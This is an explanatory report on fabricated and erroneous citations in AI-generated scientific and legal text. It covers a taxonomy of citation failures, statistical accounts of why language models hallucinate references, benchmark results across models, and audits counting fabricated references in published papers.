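# Fabricated citations in AI-written scientific and legal text, and the defenses against them

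## What a citation does, and four ways a generated one can fail

A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, book or court decision that does not exist. Carelessness and fraud produced a few long before computers could generate text. Tools built on language models now produce them as a by-product of ordinary use, and they have reached medical journals, the proceedings of leading computer-science conferences and the courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than a thousand court filings that contain fabricated citations. A related problem occurs when a model cites a real source for a claim that does not appear in it. Researchers tend to call both problems "hallucination", a loose term for fluent but false output.

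A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token that could come next. The software adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, likens this to a very advanced version of a phone's autocomplete. The probabilities reflect patterns in a huge body of training text that includes millions of academic papers. A model can therefore easily produce text that looks like a reference, with surnames, a year, a title typical of the field, a journal that publishes such work and a page range, because each piece is likely given the pieces before it. Nothing in this process looks up the reference unless someone has added a search step.

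A writer who cites a source vouches that it exists, that a reader can find it, and that it supports the sentence citing it. Most readers accept all three without checking. Citing also credits the people who did the work.

### Identifiers and provenance

Readers can find a source mostly through its identifier, a code that points to one document. Many scholarly works have a DOI (digital object identifier), which consists of a prefix beginning with 10 that stands for the registering organization, a slash, and a suffix for the work. Entering a DOI on the DOI system's website leads to the work's page. Crossref, the registry that many publishers use, keeps an open record of the work's title, authors and venue. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, gives each article its own number, the PubMed ID. The preprint server arXiv, where many computer scientists and physicists post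 papers before journals publish them, also numbers its papers.

Citations to US court decisions follow an older system based on case reporters, which are series of volumes that print decisions. A reporter citation gives the volume number, the abbreviated name of the series and the page. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, page 348. The volume number is on the book's spine or inside cover, according to Suffolk University's citation guide. Lawyers often add a pincite, the exact page of the passage they rely on, and then the court and the year.

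Identifiers make a mechanical check possible. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, researchers at Columbia University fetched the PubMed or Crossref record behind each claimed identifier and compared its text with the details in the citing paper. The method has gaps, because only about 97 million of the nearly 126 million references in that audit carried a PubMed ID, according to Practical Neurology. A dead identifier also doesn't prove that a paper is fake. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, points out that the computing society ACM displays some codes that look like DOIs but were never registered, so they lead nowhere even though the papers are real.

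A claim rests on a passage, the passage is in a document, and the document has a record in a catalogue such as PubMed, Crossref or the legal database Westlaw. The recorded path from the claim to the catalogue record is the claim's provenance. An ordinary scientific reference covers only the document and its record. A legal pincite also gives the page. Hardly any reference format covers the link between the passage and the claim, which someone has to test by reading the source.

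### Four failures

Generated citations break this chain in four ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to notice rather than by harm.

A *wholly invented reference* matches no existing document or record. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists one from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference: "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", by J. Smith and A. Patel, in the *International Journal of Financial Technology*. Neither the article nor the journal exists. A search for the title of an invented reference will find nothing, but an empty search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because the big indexes often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports.

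A *chimeric reference*, to use İlter's term, combines parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Every element is plausible, and some are genuine. Another entry on the NeurIPS list has the title of DeepFM, a real paper on predicting clicks, with the authors, year and venue of a different real paper. The break is between the document and its record, because records exist but none describes the document in the reference. Searching for any one element turns up something real, so a reader has to check that the elements belong together. Wholly invented and chimeric references are the two kinds of fabricated reference; in the other two failures, the source exists.

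With a *metadata error*, the writer clearly meant a real work but got a detail wrong, such as the year, a page or a digit of the identifier. A patient reader can usually correct the error, and this kind does the least damage of the four. People made such errors long before language models did, and other software makes them too. İlter found a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden under the name "Jo, A.", probably because a program had picked up the credit of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca. Errors like this are easy to miss because nearly everything else in the reference is right.

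An *unsupported citation* can have a flawless reference. The document exists, the record matches, and the identifier works, so looking up the reference does not expose the error, which is in the link between the passage and the claim. Liu and colleagues give an example from a federal court in Pennsylvania. A lawyer's brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a genuine state decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words, but the decision contains nothing on that point. Their taxonomy includes two related errors that looking up the reference also misses, both in the link between the passage and the document: a quotation whose exact words do not appear in the decision, and a pincite to the wrong page.

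### Two references taken apart

Some chimeric references carry a correct identifier, and these can be very hard to catch. One appears in the bibliography of *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews ways to make models look things up before they write. The entry lists the title "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with GPT-4", eight authors beginning with Jiannan Dong, the year 2023 and an arXiv identifier.

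The identifier is correct. It leads to *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which describes a method in which one model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and then revises it. But the real subtitle is "Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", and none of the eight people listed in the survey's entry is among the paper's sixteen authors.

A busy reader would see a working link and a page whose title matches the one in the reference except for the last word. Even the ending "with GPT-4" is plausible, since Madaan and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4 among other models. The author list is the clearest sign that the reference is wrong, but only a reader who compares the two lists would notice. İlter notes that in this case, looking up the identifier confirms the reference when it should expose it.

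The damage is limited, because a reader who follows the link reaches the real paper, which may well support the sentence in the survey, even though the credit goes to the wrong people. The entry also doesn't prove that a language model wrote it. İlter allows that an author working from memory, or a reference manager using a faulty source, could produce some of the same errors.

The same check gives a different result for the legal example. Liu and colleagues, who had several ChatGPT models draft court documents, discuss the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". It is correctly formatted, the volume exists, the pincite falls a few pages after the opening page, and the Second Circuit is a real federal appeals court whose decisions appear in that series. But the case at that place in the volume is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A law clerk who looks up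 the citation and reads the case name will notice the problem immediately, but one who only checks that the number leads to some decision will miss it.

A genuine identifier can hide a fabrication or expose it, depending on where it leads. The identifier in the Self-Refine entry leads to the paper that the entry distorts, which can reassure a reader who checks only that the link works. The one in the court citation leads to an unrelated case, so looking it up reveals the fabrication.

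The court citation also shows that a chimeric reference can be hard to tell from a metadata error. "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" is a generic case name. If a real decision of that name fit the argument, a charitable reader might say that the draft had the right case and the wrong number. Liu and colleagues count any mismatch between the name and the number in model output as a hallucination. Their rule is a choice, but it seems reasonable for a court, where the reader has to know which decision a lawyer is relying on.

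### One hundred references from NeurIPS

Ansari made the most detailed attempt to sort such references by type, using a list published by Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero. The company had run its checking software on 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff confirmed the entries on the list by hand. The list holds 100 references from 53 papers, and Ansari gave each reference a main category.

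| Ansari's category | Share | What it looks like | Nearest of the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | Authors, title, venue and identifier all invented | Wholly invented |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | A mixture of real and invented details | Chimeric, sometimes a metadata error |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | A working identifier that leads to a different paper | Chimeric |
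| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | Leftover template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" | Wholly invented or chimeric |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | A plausible title that no real work has | Wholly invented or chimeric |

The last label, "semantic hallucination," refers to the source's title, not to whether the source supports a claim. The table leaves out unsupported citations because GPTZero's software flags references it cannot find, and a real paper with accurate details passes. Ansari lists this among the study's limitations.

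The 66% probably overstates how many of these references were invented from nothing. Ansari defines total fabrication as zero overlap with any real work, but also describes references in that category that carry working identifiers, which are a form of overlap. One of them is "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", under the name of Mehdi Azabou and others. Ansari treats its details as invented, but the researchers who had cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper whose first author is Mehdi Azabou. The entry was therefore a chimeric reference, a garbled version of something real. Other entries among the 66 may have similar origins that nobody has traced. İlter tried to trace the parts of each fabricated reference in a different set of papers and classed nine of 13 as chimeric.

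Ansari's finding that all 100 references combined at least two types of failure should also be treated with some caution. The coding procedure assigned each reference both a primary and a secondary category, so a result of 100% was close to guaranteed. A single person also did all the coding. The specific combinations are more useful. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 had a title that sounded right for its field, so a reviewer who judges references by how plausible they sound will accept most of them.

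### Where to draw the line

Any count of fabricated references depends on which failures it includes. Another entry from the NeurIPS list cites a real paper, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", but all the authors it lists are invented. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, would count it, since their definition covers both works that do not exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) would not, because it looks only for titles that do not exist. It estimates how far the share of unmatched titles has risen above its level before language models came into use, and does not determine which individual references are fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) would class the entry as a real paper with corrupted details, separate from invented papers.

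Studies differ in how they classify errors in otherwise correct references. If only the year is wrong, *CiteAudit* (2026) labels the reference a hallucination when the error is larger than the normal gap between a preprint and its final version. Russinovich and colleagues regard a wrong year as ordinary drift and ignore it. Shmatko and colleagues leave out any error that a person could plausibly have made, such as a misspelling or a dead link, which requires judging each entry. The Columbia audit put real works with the wrong identifier in a separate class of reference errors.

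*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, uses a stricter test than most, counting a citation as fabricated only if repeated searches by hand failed and the entry contained demonstrably false details. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis uses a broader definition that also covers citations to real sources that do not support the claim, an error that no catalogue lookup can detect. Liu and colleagues use both a narrow and a broad definition in the same paper. They exclude such citations when they measure how often models hallucinate, and call the resulting figure a lower bound, but include them in the errors on which they test checking software.

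A stricter definition doesn't always give a smaller number, because the number also depends on the search. Russinovich and colleagues use a strict definition and still find that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably fabricated. GPTZero's list covers about one in a hundred papers from the same conference. The two figures can't be compared directly, because GPTZero published 100 confirmed cases out of what it describes as hundreds, while Russinovich and colleagues report everything their software flagged as probably fabricated.

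## Why language models invent references, and how often

A language model easily learns the format of a reference, which follows a few rules, from the millions of examples in its training text. But nothing about a paper on knee surgery determines its third author or first page, so a model can reliably get those details right only if that particular reference appeared in its training text and the model memorized it. Most references appear there rarely, and some never do.

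Suppose a user asks for a source on some point about knee surgery. The most likely continuation is a reference, which the model starts with a surname. If a well-known paper makes exactly this point, training has moved nearly all the probability onto its first author's surname, and then onto each later part of the reference, down to the last page number. If the model has no strong trace of such a paper, the probability spreads over dozens of surnames that are common in orthopaedics. The software still picks one, because a reference needs a surname there. The model then generates coauthors that fit the surname, a title that fits the topic and a journal that fits the title. The resulting reference is internally consistent, and nothing in its text distinguishes it from one that the model has reproduced correctly.

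For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. All three sound like the work of a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, but none has the right title or year.

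### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue on statistical grounds that some hallucination follows from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust a model until it predicts a huge body of text as well as it can. A good predictor tends to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things actually happen. New text will always contain some facts that the training text did not, so a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for facts absent from its training text.

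A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the size of this reserve as the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose a training text has ten statements about who wrote which paper. Five concern paper A, three concern paper B, and papers C and D get one each. Two statements in ten are one-offs, so the chance that the next statement concerns a paper outside these four is about 20%. A calibrated model keeps roughly 20% of its probability for such papers. But it can't tell which of the unseen statements are true, since their content is arbitrary, and the false candidates vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly everything it generates from that 20% will be false. The errors are therefore mostly about facts the model never saw, and the facts it saw once are only used to estimate how common those are.

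Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their starting point is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Take a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random plausible errors, and use the model to sort it by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it sorts wrongly. For arbitrary facts this leads to a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

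error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of examples in the training text, and s is the share of them that concern a fact appearing only once. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 possible wrong answers. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, leaving an error rate of at least 18%, less δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, so the bound gives no information. The bound is informative for very large bodies of text, such as those developers use.

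The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. The first two assumptions make the bound conservative, because real training text contains errors and words the same fact in different ways. The third fits birthdays better than references, since someone who has written five papers on a subject is more likely than a stranger to have written a sixth. The result also applies only to a model straight after pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never err, though it would predict text poorly. Later training can move a model some way towards such replies, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving them no credit.

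Kalai and Vempala themselves raise a more awkward problem with applying the argument to references. They expect most papers to appear in the training text more than once, because even an uncited paper is listed on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. If so, few references appear only once, and there is no statistical reason that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model stores what it has learned in a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, but these have to hold far more than bibliographies.

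### Famous papers and obscure ones

Researchers can check whether obscure papers appear several times in training data, at least in collections that are open to the public. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) assembled 1.92 million papers from all fields. Half had seven citations or fewer, and 37% had at most two. They then searched two large open collections for the titles of about 6,000 of these papers together with the first author's name. For papers with fewer than five citations, the average number of matches was close to zero. This is some evidence against the expectation that every paper appears several times, but it is not conclusive because the search missed any entry with different capitals or punctuation.

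The same team gave three models the title and year of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. The error rate is the share of all names on the true list or the model's list that are not on both. For papers with at most two citations, it exceeded 98% in every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of a paper's citations, after adjusting for field, year and number of authors. The prompt asked for a list of names and did not allow "unknown" as an answer, so these rates are higher than they would be for a chatbot that could decline. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a much smaller test of GPT-4.1 with 100 references, found a similar fall in errors as citations rose, and nearly word-for-word reproduction of references above roughly 1,000 citations.

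A second experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o stores some information about many obscure papers, but too weakly to reproduce their authors' names. The researchers showed the model four author lists for each paper, one real and three from other papers in the same field, and asked it to pick the real one. Even for papers with at most two citations, whose authors it could almost never name, its accuracy was 79% after correcting for lucky guesses. Some of this accuracy may come from indirect clues, such as names that suit the subject. When the researchers made the wrong lists harder to rule out by swapping in a real collaborator of the first author, the score fell but stayed far above chance.

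That fits the suspicion about capacity, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested it more directly by comparing models of different sizes. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. Each reference got a score between 0 and 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the average score follows an S-shaped curve:

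score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural dropout prevention. For a model with 8 billion, it gives 0.26 and 0.04. These are averages, and results vary widely around them because size and topic together account for only 60% of the variation.

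Larger models also recall less famous work. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations in its 8-billion-parameter version and 806 in its 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models hardly recall anything and just produce text in the format of a reference. One small model gave nine references in political science, eight of which were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with a different year each time. Another used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

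Smith and colleagues explain the curve as a signal competing with noise. A model has to store more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repeating a fact often strengthens its signal, and adding parameters reduces the interference. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody varied the training text while holding everything else fixed. If the curve is right, they estimate that reaching a score of 0.90 on an obscure topic like rural dropout prevention through growth alone would take a model of about 50 trillion parameters, some thirty times larger than the largest they tested.

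### Why author lists fail first

A model can get some parts of a reference right and others wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models produce some 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics and checked each field separately. When a prompt asked for 15 references, the models got the authors right less than 14% of the time, while the best of them got about 40% of titles and years right. The models did worse when asked for more references at once. The citation style, whether APA, Vancouver or one of six others, made no measurable difference, as one would expect if formatting is the easy part.

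It is not surprising that author lists are a weak point. A model can often guess a paper's year or journal, because there are only a few dozen plausible years and a limited number of journals in each field. An author list is harder to guess because it combines several arbitrary facts. Even with a 90% chance of getting each name right, a model would make at least one mistake in about four of every ten five-name lists.

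Chen and colleagues also looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a given field of a reference was wrong. Each probe worked well on its own field but barely better than chance on the others. The probes therefore did not find a general signal of fabrication, though one may exist. The researchers then searched the model's 1.77 million neurons, its basic computing units, for those whose activity correlated with errors in a particular field, and found between 30 and 224 per field. To test whether these neurons help cause the errors, they switched the neurons off or multiplied their activity by four, then had the model write references again.

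| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons off | Its neurons at four times strength | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

The percentages are the share of references with that field correct. Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in every row, drastically for titles, so these units do seem to contribute to the errors. The evidence for a remedy is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Compared with the untouched model, switching the neurons off improved titles and authors, left DOIs about the same, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each condition also had only about 100 references, so the gain in titles is six or seven references. The result is interesting, but it covers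 one model and one discipline, and this method is unlikely to repair citations soon.

### Filling gaps in biomedical papers

The earliest careful counts date from 2023, when Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from ChatGPT and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, the Columbia group that audited published reference lists, ran the largest recent test in biomedicine (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it with authors, journal, year and a PubMed ID or DOI. The models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026.

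Software searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and people reviewed the matches. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of these indexes, and as verifiable if the title was real and at least one identifier led to the same paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated references and 30.9% were verifiable. Another 12.0% had a real title but no identifier that led to the paper, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined. One real title, on immunotherapy, came with the identifier of an economics paper.

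Verifiable is a low standard, because a real paper can still have the wrong authors. In the verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Usually the first author was correct and the model had invented the rest. Over all responses, 14.9% were right in every field. The best models look very different depending on which standard a reader applies:

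| Model | Verifiable | Authors right, among verifiable | Right in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

No model scored above 54.6% in the last column. A user who only clicked the links would find Sonnet 4.5 as good as Opus 4.6, though Sonnet got every field right less than half as often.

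Fabrication rates ranged from 98.4% for the tiny Ministral 3B to 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of the time and got every field of the reference right 31.8% of the time. They did better than the average for all 26 models, but Topaz and colleagues caution that newer models may also benefit from more recent training text.

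None of the models had web search, which can change the pattern of errors. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found that search tools invented no articles but gave some real ones the wrong titles.

### What a matching rule can do to a rate

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected even more references, 69,557, from ten mostly smaller commercial models. The prompts covered about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. About 42% of all the references failed the check, with published rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are hard to interpret because one feature of the study's design raises them and another lowers them.

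In part of the experiment, Naser gave the models a list of real papers and told them to choose five. The overall rates appear to include those answers, which lowers them. When the models had to produce references from memory, 55.0% of the references failed if the prompt asked for the most influential papers and 74.1% if it asked for recent advances. The overall figure of 42% could not be lower than both if it covered only those two kinds of prompt.

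The matching rule, by contrast, inflates the measured hallucination rate. Software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a database record, and anything under 80 counted as hallucinated. But 58% of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, it judged 71 to be real. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the overall rate from 42% to 17%, and Haiku 4.5's rate from 56.8% to 22.8%.

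The comparisons within the test are probably more reliable than the absolute failure rates. All ten models did worse on recent work than on classics. As a group, they also failed more often on structural engineering (50.1%) than on AI research (26.6%), which fills much of the open web. Both differences fit the evidence on famous and obscure papers, as does the finding that titles produced by only one model were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles produced by three or more. Models that have learned the same real reference converge on it, but their invented references differ. However, some of that agreement may come from the supplied lists.

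Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only because people ask for them. In a control condition, the models explained the same topics and produced no citations in 3,030 answers. But the prompt for that condition told them not to cite papers or authors, so the result shows that they can follow that instruction and leaves open how often they would cite unprompted. There is reason to think that models increasingly do so. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a study of models on research-level mathematics, compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors. The newer models cited far more, so the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs, even where the share of fakes did not. The paper conjectures that this is because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so that without a search tool, the models still cite but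 invent the references they would otherwise have looked up.

### Court documents from eight versions of ChatGPT

Legal drafting gives much lower rates. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default in the free service. The prompts asked for documents like those that had got people into trouble in court, and the models' drafts contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted both cases that did not exist and the mismatches of name and number described earlier.

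The early GPT-3.5 models failed on around 25% of their citations. The failure rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o version is too large to put down to chance. Eight versions from one company, all of them old by now, are weak evidence of a trend, but they do show that a newer model can fail more often than an older one.

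A fabrication rate of a few percent per citation adds up over a whole document. In a brief with 20 citations, a rate of 1.23% gives a 22% chance of at least one fabricated case, and a rate of 6.57% gives a 74% chance, if the errors are independent. Newer model versions also include more citations per document and cite less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had themselves been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. Less famous cases take longer to check, and a busy lawyer is less likely to notice that one of them is wrong.

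### Why the legal and biomedical rates differ

The 55.4% and 6.57% figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that models are eight times more reliable in law than in medicine. In the legal test, the model chooses what to argue and which cases to cite, so it can keep to decisions that appear often in its training text. In the biomedical test, the model is given a sentence and has to find a paper for it, however obscure the point.

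The choice of passages also made the task harder. The researchers picked 50 of the 69 because the missing reference had been a fabricated one in the published paper. Some of those sentences may have no suitable paper to cite, in which case the only right response is to decline, and most models almost never did. The titles the models invented bore little resemblance to the fabricated ones already in print, so the models were not simply repeating them. When Topaz and colleagues adjusted every model's results to the same mix of passages, the rates barely changed. That adjustment makes the models comparable with one another, but it keeps the mix at 50 to 19, so it can't show what the rates would be for a more ordinary set of passages.

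The third difference is in the models. The 55.4% is an average that includes some very small models that few people would use to write a paper, while Liu and colleagues tested only what ChatGPT offered its users. A comparison within one model suggests that this difference matters a good deal. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references of its choice for each, without search. Their software verified 78.3% of the references at low reasoning effort, where the model did little intermediate work before answering, and 84.8% at high effort. When GPT-5.5 had to fill specific gaps in biomedical passages, 75.8% of its responses were verifiable.

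The gap-filling test required a working identifier, while the other test required a matching first author. Even so, the difference in results is smaller than one would expect if freedom of choice explained everything. This doesn't make the task irrelevant, but a large part of the gap between the two headline rates seems to come from which models the researchers included.

Few such tests have covered models released since the middle of 2026. Some recent evidence on recall comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law questions based on real court decisions. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models recalled any Thai law. This fits the evidence on obscure papers, since Thai statutes probably make up little of most training text.

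The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested dates from May 2026, and it is still unknown how often later models would invent a paper for the same 69 passages.

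## Fabricated references in published science and medicine

An author or reviewer may catch an invented reference before publication, so tests of how often models invent references are a poor guide to how many end up in print. Since the start of 2026, several groups have tried to count the published ones directly. Their figures range from one reference in 24,000 to one in six, and much of the difference comes from their methods.

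### Two counts of biomedical papers

Topaz and colleagues published the Columbia audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They took about 2.5 million papers, dating from January 2023 to February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical articles. They compared 97.1 million references with the records their identifiers pointed to, then filtered out harmless mismatches, using AI to separate fabrications from such things as informally abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The researchers searched four indexes for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the indexes had it.

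Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP. Most of those papers (2,564) had only one or two. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a rate of one in 277. Over the same period, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 to 56.9.

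News accounts disagree about the audit's precision, the share of flagged references that are fabricated. CIDRAP gives 91%, which would mean about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are genuine. Even a precision of 70% would leave about 2,800 fabricated references, and the rise over time would still be real unless the software had become much less precise from one year to the next. The number of fabrications the audit missed is even less certain. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that they caught.

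*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, many of them outside medicine. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (which hosts working papers in social science and law) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, removed entries that were not academic works, searched again with cleaned-up titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail this search because the indexes lack the work or software has misread the title. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treat that rate as normal and attribute the later excess to language models.

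By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

Both teams see the steepest rise begin around the middle of 2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 partly to publication lag, since journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. Preprint servers have no such lag but show the same delay, so publication lag can't be the whole explanation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the rise came when chatbots gained search and research functions and people began using them to find sources as well as to polish prose.

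### Why one count is twenty times the other

Both teams studied PubMed Central, but their rates there differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which is roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references, given about 39 checked references per paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports an excess of 27 per 10,000 references. It estimates that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers.

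The main cause is probably that the Columbia method can only check references that have an identifier. An invented paper has none, so it enters the audit only if the model also made up an identifier, or if a person or some software attached one from another paper. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a DOI or a PubMed ID was enough for a reference to qualify, while Practical Neurology mentions only PubMed identifiers. Either way, some 28.5 million references, about 11 per paper, fell outside the audit, and invented references are likely to be overrepresented among them.

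A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole gap. If the higher rate is right, 10,000 papers should contain around 1,350 fabricated references, of which the Columbia method finds about 50. The same papers have around 114,000 references without a usable identifier, and a little over 1% of those would have to be fabricated to account for the missing 1,300. That rate is high for journal articles but below the one estimated for SSRN.

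Other differences probably contribute. The Columbia filters discard doubtful cases, which reduces false positives but misses some fabrications. The excess method can overcount, because it treats anything that makes titles harder to match after 2022 as fabrication. Authors may now cite more very recent preprints or other works that the indexes don't cover, and a model asked to tidy a bibliography may garble the title of a real paper. There is some evidence that language models cause much of the excess. Across arXiv's subfields, the excess is larger where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44.

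The Columbia count, including its widely quoted rate of one paper in 277, is best read as a minimum. The higher estimate is probably closer to the total, but it doesn't identify which references editors need to correct.

### A rate of 17% that became 0.14%

A count of failed searches can greatly overstate fabrication, as an audit by İlter shows. In the first version, from January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no digital object, and took this as evidence that models were routinely inventing identifiers. After a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter rechecked the data and in November replaced the paper with a corrected version, which puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%.

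The January software read references from PDF files, and converting a PDF to plain text often loses the spaces between words. The pattern it used to find DOIs accepted letters, dots, colons and slashes after the true end of the identifier, so when a space was missing, it included the text that followed. One valid DOI, 10.1145/3544548.3581340, was sent to the DOI system with the word "URL" and a web address attached. The lookup failed, and the software recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the identifier, and another 33 had identifiers that were cut off.

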